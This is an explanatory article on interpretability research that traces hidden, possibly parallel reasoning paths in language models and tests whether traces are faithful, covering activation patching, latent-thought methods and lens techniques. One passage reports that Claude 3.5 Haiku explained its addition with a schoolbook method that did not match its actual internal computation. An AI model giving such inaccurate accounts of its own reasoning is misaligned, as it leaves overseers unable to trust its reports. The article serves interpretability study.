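# Tracing parallel reasoning paths inside neural networks and checking that the traces are faithful

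## Reasoning paths inside a network and what a faithful trace must show

A reasoning path is a chain of intermediate results inside a neural network that leads towards an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a question of several steps correctly without writing down any of the steps. Any steps the network took exist only as numbers in its internal state, and several chains of them may run at once. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how those numbers produce the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. A trace is an observer's account of a reasoning path, given as a list of steps or a graph.

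Completing the invented prompt "The capital of the country that contains Valencia is" takes two steps, from city to country and from country to capital. There is a Valencia in Spain and another in Venezuela, so the first step has two possible results, one leading to Madrid and the other to Caracas. If the model outputs "Madrid", the obvious trace is Valencia → Spain → Madrid. The output alone does not confirm this trace, because training could instead have produced a direct link from "Valencia" to "Madrid" with no country in between.

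### How a transformer computes an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both compute something from the current vector and add the result back in. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, layer $\ell$ does this:

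$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

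Since each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this to expand a one-layer model without MLPs into a sum of end-to-end paths, one straight from the embedding to the output layer and one through each attention head. Deeper models cannot be separated into paths as cleanly, because MLPs are nonlinear and later heads work on what earlier ones wrote. But the architecture does not require one computation to finish before another begins. Some layers could write a vector for Spain at the token "Valencia" while others write one for Venezuela, or one that already favours "Madrid".

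A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a reasoning path can be in one pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies depth as the main bottleneck for unwritten steps. Longer problems need several passes, and models usually carry information from one pass to the next as written text. A latent reasoning model instead carries a latent thought, a hidden vector that it receives as its next input in place of a written token.

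### What can run in parallel

"Parallel reasoning" covers several different arrangements, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

In one arrangement, separate routes combine into a single answer. The route through Spain and the direct link from Valencia, for example, might both raise the score of "Madrid". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a two-step route through Texas operated alongside a shortcut to Austin. For the sum 36 + 59, one route produced a rough total near 92 while another produced a last digit of 5, and together they gave 95. The addition routes supply different parts of the answer, so the model needs both. The shortcut to Austin partly duplicates the route through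 Texas, so if a test disabled that route, the shortcut could keep the answer intact.

A single state can also hold several candidate values. Here the vector at "Valencia" would contain components for both Spain and Venezuela, with the choice still open. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar when a model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, internal features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model reworded the line to suit "habit", which showed that the second candidate could influence the output. Output probabilities alone would not have shown this, because a model that gives "Madrid" 70 per cent and "Caracas" 20 per cent may have carried both countries, or may have direct links of different strengths from "Valencia"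 to the two capitals.

The third arrangement, a search frontier, extends over time. A frontier is the set of graph nodes that a search has reached and may expand next. For example, a latent reasoning model might hold Spain and Venezuela in one latent thought, then Madrid and Caracas in the next. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search a graph in this way, whereas a model that writes its steps has to pick one branch each time it samples a token. A claim of internal search needs evidence both that one vector contains several candidates and that the next contains what can be reached from them.

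All of this happens inside one run of the model. Much of the literature uses a similar term, "parallel thinking", for methods that use several runs. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) defines it as generating $N$ written outputs independently for the same prompt and then combining them, for instance by majority vote or with a separate scoring model. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the term in the same way and points out that combining only the final answers discards any correct steps in runs that ended wrongly. For the Valencia prompt, seven runs out of ten might write "Spain, so Madrid" and three "Venezuela, so Caracas", and a majority vote would return Madrid. These paths can be read directly in the outputs. The runs share no hidden state, so overwriting a vector in one doesn't change the other nine.

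### The two meanings of superposition

The word "superposition" has two uses here, and both concern vectors that hold more than one thing.

Feature superposition is about storage. A feature, in the simplest picture, is a direction in the space of hidden vectors that stands for a concept. The superposition hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it, is that a model encodes far more features than its vectors have dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, only nearly so, and this affects every attempt to read them. Write the state at "Valencia" as $h = \alpha_S\phi_S + \alpha_V\phi_V + \dots$, where $\phi_S$ and $\phi_V$ are unit-length directions for Spain and Venezuela and the $\alpha$s are their strengths. Measuring $h$ along the Spain direction gives

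$$\phi_S \cdot h = \alpha_S + \alpha_V(\phi_S \cdot \phi_V) + \dots$$

so the reading for Spain includes a little of everything else that is active. A faint second candidate may be nothing more than this interference. For large language models, feature superposition remains a hypothesis. Its usual evidence is single neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, and Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can appear even when features do not outnumber neurons.

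In superposition of paths, a hidden state holds several candidate steps for one problem at one moment because the model has not yet settled on one. Zhu and colleagues borrow the word "superposition" from quantum mechanics and liken a sampled token to a collapsed state. Their proof shows that this can happen without any crowding of features. It gives every token its own direction at right angles to all the others, and each latent thought still holds many graph nodes. Conversely, a network could pack a hundred thousand concepts into a few thousand dimensions and still hold only Spain on the Valencia prompt.

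### What makes a trace faithful

A faithful explanation, by the usual definition, accurately represents the model's true reasoning process. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) takes this definition from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, but notes that nobody knows the true process of a complex model, so an explanation cannot be checked against it.

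A trace is faithful when its steps are ones the network used to reach its output. Researchers test this by changing a step inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the trace predicts. For example, if the network went from Valencia to Spain to Madrid, then changing the middle step to France should change the answer to Paris.

The theory of causal abstraction makes this exact. It treats the trace as a small program $\mathcal{H}$ with a variable $X$, here the country, and proposes that some part $Z$ of the hidden state of the network $\mathcal{N}$ plays the role of $X$. Take a base input $b$, the Valencia prompt, and a counterfactual input $c$, the same prompt with Lyon. Write $X(c)$ and $Z(c)$ for the values that $X$ and $Z$ take on the Lyon prompt. Now run both systems on $b$, but force the chosen variable to its value from $c$. The trace passes if the outputs agree:

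$$\mathcal{N}_{Z \leftarrow Z(c)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b)$$

The program's logic makes the right-hand side Paris, while the left-hand side is whatever the network outputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this operation an interchange intervention and counts each match between the two sides as one piece of evidence for the trace. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of matches over many pairs of inputs as a graded score of how well the program approximates the network.

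Agreement on ordinary inputs is too weak a test, because a lookup table from cities to capitals could match the network on every question of this form without representing the country. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) therefore requires the explanation and the network to also match under corresponding manipulations of their internal variables. It treats the severity of the manipulations as part of the claim. A faithfulness score means little without a description of the interventions used, because a trace that holds up when an experimenter swaps a few coordinates of the hidden state may fail when the experimenter swaps half of them.

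A model's own explanation is also a trace and has to meet the same standard. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 from 36 + 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was plausible and gave the right total, but it did not match the two routes described above, which their analysis had found.

Researchers disagree about how much weight written steps deserve. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts that stops when it finds a connection. A single forward pass cannot keep searching for as long as a problem demands, so they prefer to assess reasoning from traces that the model writes out. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out the opposing hypothesis, that reasoning happens mostly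 in hidden states. It predicts that editing hidden states should alter the reasoning even where the written steps are partial, absent or unfaithful, and testing this could distinguish the two views. For short questions like the Valencia prompt, where the model writes no steps, an experiment of that kind is the only way to find out how the model reasons.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence that a network used a step comes in four grades of increasing strength.

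The weakest evidence for a step is that an observer can decode it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. A probe fitted on several hundred other cities might return "Spain" for the state at "Valencia". This would show that the information is available in the state, but not that any later layer depends on it. A complicated enough probe may also compute the country itself, so Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes and comparing them with probes fitted to random representations. The order in which steps become decodable also doesn't establish the order in which the network computed them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested Llama 3, a model from Meta, on questions that chain four facts, and found the final answer decodable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate result.

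*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives a clear example of a step that could be decoded even when the model did not use it for the task. The researchers gave a model short passages whose language was evident but never named, and set four kinds of task. The name of the language, such as "Spanish", was about equally readable from the hidden states in all four, so a probe would have scored them about the same. The researchers then replaced the representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

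A step earns more credit if removing it matters. Ablation means removing or zeroing part of the internal state to see what changes: delete the Spain direction at "Valencia" and check whether the probability of "Madrid" falls. For a direction $w$, the edited state is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Either result can mislead. A fall may only mean that the edit broke something. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeroing activations or adding noise can push the network into states it never enters in normal use. If there is no fall, the step may still be in use, because a redundant route, such as the direct link from Valencia to Madrid, can preserve the answer. Such links are common enough to matter. Pan and colleagues report a study in which performance dropped by nearly a factor of three once direct shortcuts were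 gone.

Replacement is a more demanding test, because the trace has to predict the new answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. If the state saved at "Lyon" replaces the state at "Valencia", the answer should change to "Paris", a word that random damage is unlikely to produce.

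Experimenters often score a patch by how far it moves the output. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Madrid" is −4 on the Valencia prompt and +4 on the Lyon prompt, and the patch brings the Valencia run to +2. The patch has then recovered (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75 per cent, of the difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric, and of how to corrupt the input, could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

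The Claude study used a narrower edit, which swapped the strengths of two concept directions and left the rest of the state unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, though the prompt named neither animal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, across 50 two-step questions, the predicted answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is strong evidence that the models used hidden intermediate steps to answer many of these questions. The failures are harder to interpret, since the network may have taken another route or the edit may have missed part of the representation.

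A trace earns the highest grade when no rival trace does as well. A successful swap from Spain to France has the rival explanation that the pasted vector might already contain some "Paris" and supply the answer directly, without any later layer looking up the capital. Timing can help separate the two explanations, because a vector that carries the country must be swapped in early enough for later layers to find the capital. On their own questions, the Claude researchers found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, at the median, than swaps of the answer.

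The accounts also imply different results for other questions. Swapping a vector that represents the country should change the answers about its capital, language and continent, whereas swapping one that only contains "Paris" should not change the language or continent. In one demonstration, researchers swapped the vector for France with the one for China in prompts about all three, and each answer changed to the one for China. Across 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap made the predicted answer the model's top answer in 76 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only faintly readable before the swap. A test like this can rule out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of, and more than one trace may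 be consistent with the results.

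## How one vector can carry several search paths

To search several branches of a graph at once, a model needs a vector that holds more than one node, and it needs to get that vector into its next forward pass. Written reasoning makes it difficult to pass the vector on, because the final layer's output returns to the first layer only as the embedding of a single token. Later positions can still attend to what the layers computed earlier. Latent reasoning models feed back a vector that can carry more information than one token's embedding.

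### Three ways to feed a thought back

At position $t$, the last layer outputs a vector $h_t$. In written reasoning, the model outputs a token $k$, and the next input is that token's embedding, $x_{t+1} = e(k)$.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the token and returns the hidden state itself:

$$x_{t+1} = h_t$$

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, mostly using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A marker token after the question switches the model into latent mode, and a second marker switches it back to text. The researchers trained a classifier to decide when to switch back, but using a fixed number of latent thoughts worked about as well.

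Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, put a small learned network between the output and the next input. It consists of a two-layer MLP followed by a normalisation step:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h_t))$$

Output vectors and input vectors may follow different conventions, and a learned map can translate between them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, argue that this mismatch is serious in models above about seven billion parameters, which usually have separate embedding and output matrices. Their method goes through the vocabulary instead. It turns $h_t$ into token probabilities $p_k$ as usual, then feeds in the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

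$$x_{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\, e(k)$$

In Soft Thinking, a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Spain" and 0.3 to "Venezuela" receives $0.7\,e(\text{Spain}) + 0.3\,e(\text{Venezuela})$ as its next input. The method needs no training, so it works on existing models. But those models weren't trained on such mixtures, and long runs can collapse into repetition. The method therefore ends the latent phase once the probabilities stay concentrated on a few tokens for several consecutive steps. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open model, from 83.8 to 86.3 per cent and shortened the reasoning by 11.6 per cent.

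A model given a mixed input may not follow every option in it. The derivation by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the model's response to a mixture is close to the mixture of its responses to the separate tokens. Transformers are nonlinear, so one option could dominate the response. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) argues that models under Soft Thinking follow only one path.

### How Coconut and CODI learn to use latent thoughts

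Coconut trains a model on questions with written solutions, replacing the written steps with latent thoughts in stages. In the initial stage, the model learns to write every step. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent thoughts replace the first $k$ steps, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. With $c = 1$ and a three-step solution, the stage 1 sequence has one thought, steps two and three in words, and the answer after the question. The stage 3 sequence has only three thoughts and the answer after the question.

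The training loss covers only the text that follows the thoughts, so it doesn't specify what a thought should contain. Corrections from that text pass back through the thoughts, so training favours content that helps predict the later steps. The stages were essential. On ProsQA, the graph-search task described below, Coconut reached 97.0 per cent accuracy with them. A model that went straight to the final stage reached 76.1 per cent, no better than one trained on answers alone.

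CODI replaces the stages with self-distillation, in which one network acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the network sees the question with its written solution and learns to produce both the solution and the answer. As the student, it sees only the question, generates six latent thoughts and then answers. A further loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". Over the $M$ layers of the network, this loss is

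$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \left| \mathrm{sg}[h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{teacher}}] - h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{student}} \right|$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that this term adjusts the student's state but not the teacher's. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary prediction losses of the two roles. Shen and colleagues leave out the last written step because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that step, and the teacher's state at the colon would then contain little of the reasoning. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-2 scored 43.7 per cent with CODI, 44.1 per cent with written reasoning and 34.1 per cent with Coconut. The gap between CODI and written reasoning was larger with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 55.6 per cent with CODI and 61.6 per cent with written reasoning.

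Neither method rewards a model for keeping several paths open. If parallel search appears, it does so because it helps the model predict later text or reach the answer.

### ProsQA, a task that calls for search

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA so that a model would have to search for the answer. Each question lists facts about people and invented categories, then asks which of two categories a person belongs to. One example has 23 facts and ends "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The facts form a directed graph, and the right answer is the category reachable from Tom. In this example, the path is Tom → terpus → brimpus → lempus.

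Tom is also a dumpus, which is a dead end. Terpus leads to fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus. Lorpus is a dead end, and fompus leads only to yerpus, which is another. Scrompus can be reached from two other people in the question, Alex and Davis, so a model cannot rule it out merely for having no incoming links. Questions have an average of 23 nodes, 36 edges and a shortest path of 3.8 steps. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

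GPT-2 scored 77.5 per cent with written reasoning, compared with 97.0 per cent for Coconut. The written chains often followed a wrong branch, then either used a made-up fact to leave it or ended at a category that was not part of the question. To examine the latent thoughts, Hao and colleagues made the model resume writing after one or two of them and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In one case, "lempus" had the highest probability after the first thought, at 0.33. After the second, "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, had a probability of 0.87. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all nodes at one distance before moving to the next.

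Their own comparisons weaken the case. A model that went through the same training stages without latent thoughts scored 95.5 per cent on ProsQA, so high accuracy there does not require a search carried from thought to thought. A spread of output probabilities may also reflect uncertainty about the next word. Separately, Zhu and colleagues showed by construction that a transformer can run such a search in its latent thoughts.

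### A transformer built to search in parallel

The construction is a two-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights. Its prompt lists each edge of the graph as a source node, a target node and an edge marker. It then gives the two candidate answers, a reasoning marker and the root, which is the node where the search starts. Every node $v$ has an embedding $u_v$ of length one, at right angles to all the others. Each vector has two empty regions, called buffers, where the model can store copies of other tokens.

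Let $\mathcal{V}_c$ be the set of nodes that can be reached from the root in at most $c$ steps, and $|\mathcal{V}_c|$ the number of nodes in it. With the right weights, the latent thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{V}_c|}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_c} u_v$$

The vector $t_c$ is the sum of the embeddings of all the nodes the search has reached, scaled to length one. These nodes include the whole frontier and the nodes the search passed earlier. Because the embeddings are at right angles to each other, the dot product of $t_c$ and $u_v$, the embedding of node $v$, is positive if the search has reached $v$ and zero if it has not.

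The first layer stores each complete edge at its edge marker. One attention head copies the source node, two positions earlier, into the marker's first buffer, and another copies the target node, one position earlier, into the second. Three more heads prepare the final answer. Two copy the candidates to the reasoning marker, and one copies the last thought to an answer marker at the end.

The second layer moves the search forward with a single attention head, which compares the current thought with the source node at each edge marker. An edge matches if its source is among the nodes in the thought. The head divides nearly all its attention equally among the matching edges and adds their target nodes to the thought. Because it processes all the matching edges at once, following ten branches takes no more steps than following one.

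Attention weights are never exactly zero, so the sum includes small amounts of nodes the search has not reached, and some nodes have larger coefficients than others. To correct this, the MLP sets every coefficient below a small threshold to zero and every other coefficient to one. Rescaling the result to length one gives $t_{c+1}$, and the cycle can repeat with the same model weights.

The construction needs at most $D$ latent thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps on any shortest path between two connected nodes. For fixed-depth transformers that write out their reasoning, the best result known to Zhu and colleagues was $O(n^2)$ tokens for a graph of $n$ nodes. If a graph has 100 nodes and a diameter of 6, six latent thoughts are enough, whereas the bound for written reasoning grows with $100^2 = 10{,}000$. That bound is an upper limit, and Zhu and colleagues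 left open whether written reasoning could use far fewer tokens, so their result does not prove that latent thoughts are strictly more powerful. The construction also needs a wide model, with at least one dimension for every token in the vocabulary.

### Six nodes worked by hand

Take a graph with nodes A to F and five edges: A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E and F → D. The root is A, and the question is whether A leads to E or to F. Write each thought as six coefficients, in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and ignore the faint leakage. The search begins with the root alone:

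$$t_0 = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

Two edges start at A, so each receives half the attention. The normalisation in the first layer has scaled the stored targets by $1/\sqrt{3}$, so B and C each gain $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.58 = 0.29$. The thought is now $(1, 0.29, 0.29, 0, 0, 0)$. The MLP turns all three nonzero entries into ones, and rescaling gives

$$t_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) \approx (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0, 0)$$

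Four edges now have a source in the thought. Each gets a quarter of the attention and adds 0.14 to its target, which gives $(0.58, 0.72, 0.72, 0.14, 0.14, 0)$. D and E have entered together, from different branches. The edge F → D contributes nothing, because the thought does not contain F. After the MLP and rescaling,

$$t_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{5}}(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) \approx (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0)$$

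A third step would change nothing, as no edge leads from these five nodes to F.

To answer, the model combines this thought with the two candidates. Each node gets one point if it has been reached and one point if it is a candidate. E scores two because it is both, F scores one as a candidate, and A to D score one each as reached nodes. The answer marker also scores one, so the length of the vector is $\sqrt{2^2 + 6 \times 1^2} = \sqrt{10}$. Dividing by this length gives final scores of $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$ for E and $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ for everything else, so the model outputs E.

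A model that writes out its reasoning chain has to name either B or C after A. C leads to E one step later, but B leads to D, a dead end, where the model must go back to A or guess. The model's depth limits how far it can look ahead in one forward pass, so on a graph with many long branches it often has to choose before it can identify the right one.

### Trained models beside the construction

A proof of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a model which answers correctly uses this mechanism. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training could produce the mechanism, while *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) questions whether trained models use it.

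Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions with solutions of three or four steps. They gave each node its own token, as in the construction, and used Coconut's staged training. The model answered almost every question correctly. With written reasoning, the same architecture got about 75 per cent right, and a twelve-layer version got 83 per cent.

They then looked for signs of the mechanism. In the first layer, nearly all the attention from edge markers went to their own source and target nodes, as predicted. In the second layer, edges that started at a reached node received an average attention score of 2.12 from the first thought, against 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth thought, the averages had moved closer together, to 0.29 and 0.12, with wide variation within both groups.

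They also multiplied each thought by the embedding of every node, which measures how strongly the thought points towards that node. The table gives the averages over three training runs. After each thought, the frontier nodes are those whose distance from the root, in steps, equals the number of thoughts so far. The optimal nodes are the frontier nodes on the solution path.

| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
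|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable yet | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| All reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

Reachable nodes stand out from the rest, which fits the construction. But the construction weights them all equally, and the trained model does not. By the fourth thought, the optimal node scores about four times the frontier average, even though that average includes the optimal node. The later thoughts seem to put much more weight on one node than on the alternatives, rather than spreading it evenly.

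One explanation is that the training targets were always on the solution path. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained another version whose target at each stage was a random frontier node. It also answered almost every question correctly, and its thoughts still leaned towards the optimal nodes. The researchers left the reason for future work.

All these measurements are observations of attention and similarity, the lowest grade of evidence for a reasoning path. They show that a thought contains information about several nodes, but not that the model uses that information.

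### How many traces fit in one vector

Coconut lets training determine what a thought contains. In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to carry a chosen number of traces. Like Soft Thinking, their method, CoT2, feeds back a probability-weighted mix of embeddings, but it also sets a target for the probabilities at every step.

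One of their tasks gives the model a list of numbers and asks it to put a plus or minus sign before each, so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. Each choice of signs is one trace, a sequence of running totals, and three numbers allow eight traces. A budget $B$ sets how many of them the model should follow. For budgets above one, training selects the $B$ traces whose final totals are closest to zero. The target probability of a running total $g$ at step $t$ is the share of the selected traces that pass through it:

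$$\alpha^*_{t,g} = \frac{\text{number of selected traces with total } g \text{ at step } t}{B}$$

With $B = 1$, the targets are −2, then −3, then 1, which is ordinary step-by-step training on the correct solution. With $B = 2$, the first target splits its weight equally between 2 and −2, and the second between 3 and −3. With $B = 8$, the second target puts a quarter of its weight on each of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The last target is always the correct answer alone.

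A larger budget postpones the choice between branches, but the vector must have room for them. Gozeten and colleagues measured the accuracy of small two-layer models on lists of four numbers, which allow sixteen traces:

| Traces followed | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

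In 16 dimensions, following eight traces worked best, and following all sixteen was no better than following one. In 32 dimensions, following four or more traces gave close to perfect results.

A geometric argument explains why there must be a limit. Suppose a vector has to record which $B$ states out of $v$ possible ones are active, and a later layer has to recover that set even after noise of size $\delta$ has shifted the vector. Each possible set then needs its own ball of radius $\delta$, and the balls cannot overlap. Token embeddings have length at most one, so all the balls must fit inside a larger ball of radius $1 + \delta$. Comparing volumes gives, for $\delta \le 1$, a minimum number of dimensions $d$:

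$$d \;\ge\; \frac{B \log(v/B)}{\log(2/\delta)}$$

With 1,000 possible states and noise of 0.1, a vector needs at least 16 dimensions to carry 10 active states and at least 27 to carry 20. These minimums may not be sufficient. Embeddings at right angles would need 1,000 dimensions, so a model can come near the minimums only by relying on feature superposition. Part of the noise that the later layer must tolerate then comes from the other branches.

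The trained models spread their probabilities roughly as intended. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and an even split over 2, 4 and 8 running totals has an entropy of 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. In a one-layer model, Gozeten and colleagues measured 0.69, 1.37 and 1.96 at the first three steps, then 0.25 at the answer. This confirms that the model learned its targets, but not that it computed each set of totals from the one before, because the original numbers stay visible in the prompt and the model could recalculate the totals from them.

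On a version of ProsQA, CoT2 scored 93.4 per cent, Coconut scored 90.0 and a model that wrote out its reasoning scored 68.5. CoT2 had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on every path that a search program had found, while the model that wrote out its reasoning was trained only on the correct path.

Gozeten and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the signs task, by constructing one that stores each running total in separate coordinates. Each additional number in the list doubles the number of totals, so the construction needs $2^{n+1} + n + 2$ dimensions for a list of $n$ numbers. Four numbers require 38 dimensions, and twenty require more than two million.

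## Reading candidate steps from hidden states

In the two-layer ProsQA model, every graph node had its own token, so Zhu and colleagues could compare a latent thought with each node's embedding and see which nodes it pointed towards. The middle layers of a large language model have no ready-made set of labels like this, so a lens is used to convert a hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the state. On the Valencia prompt, a good lens would list "Spain" at some middle layer, before "Madrid" replaces it near the output. Whether "Spain" appears depends heavily on how the lens converts the middle-layer state into token scores.

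### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens sends the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ straight to the output layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last vector into token scores. The result shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer, applies this lens to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Gemma 3 4B is an open Google model with 34 layers. In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

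The logit lens needs no fitting, but it assumes that every layer stores concepts in the same coordinates as the last one. This is roughly true near the output, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. It may not hold in earlier layers, because later layers may move a concept from one direction to another. For example, the output layer of a two-dimensional model might take the score for "the" from the first coordinate and the score for "Spain" from the second. If an early layer stores Spain in the first coordinate, a state of (4, 1) represents Spain strongly, but the logit lens gives "the" a score of 4 and "Spain" a score of 1.

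The tuned lens tries to correct this by learning a translation for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, called the bias:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the translation until the readout matches the model's final output probabilities as closely as possible. This makes intermediate steps harder to find. If a state contains Spain and a request for a capital, a translation that returns "Madrid" scores better than one that returns "Spain", even if the model has not yet looked up the capital.

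*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, shows both problems on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, crowding out "Mars". The logit lens found "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but before 58% depth it returned fragments such as "vah". In the first third of the network, the tuned lens hardly used the hidden state. Its matrix left the vector almost unchanged, and its advantage in predicting the output came from its bias, which is the same for every input.

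### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It describes a hidden state by the average effect such states have on the model's current or later outputs.

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector $\delta$ to the state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at that position and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the alteration is close to linear:

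$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final state changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier state.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the use that this prompt makes of it. On the Valencia prompt, strengthening the Spain direction might mostly raise "Madrid", because the prompt asks for a capital. Few other texts about Spain ask for its capital. What they are more likely to have in common is that a stronger Spain direction makes the word "Spain" more likely somewhere. The J-lens therefore averages over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

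$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read a state, the lens applies the matrix and then the ordinary output steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

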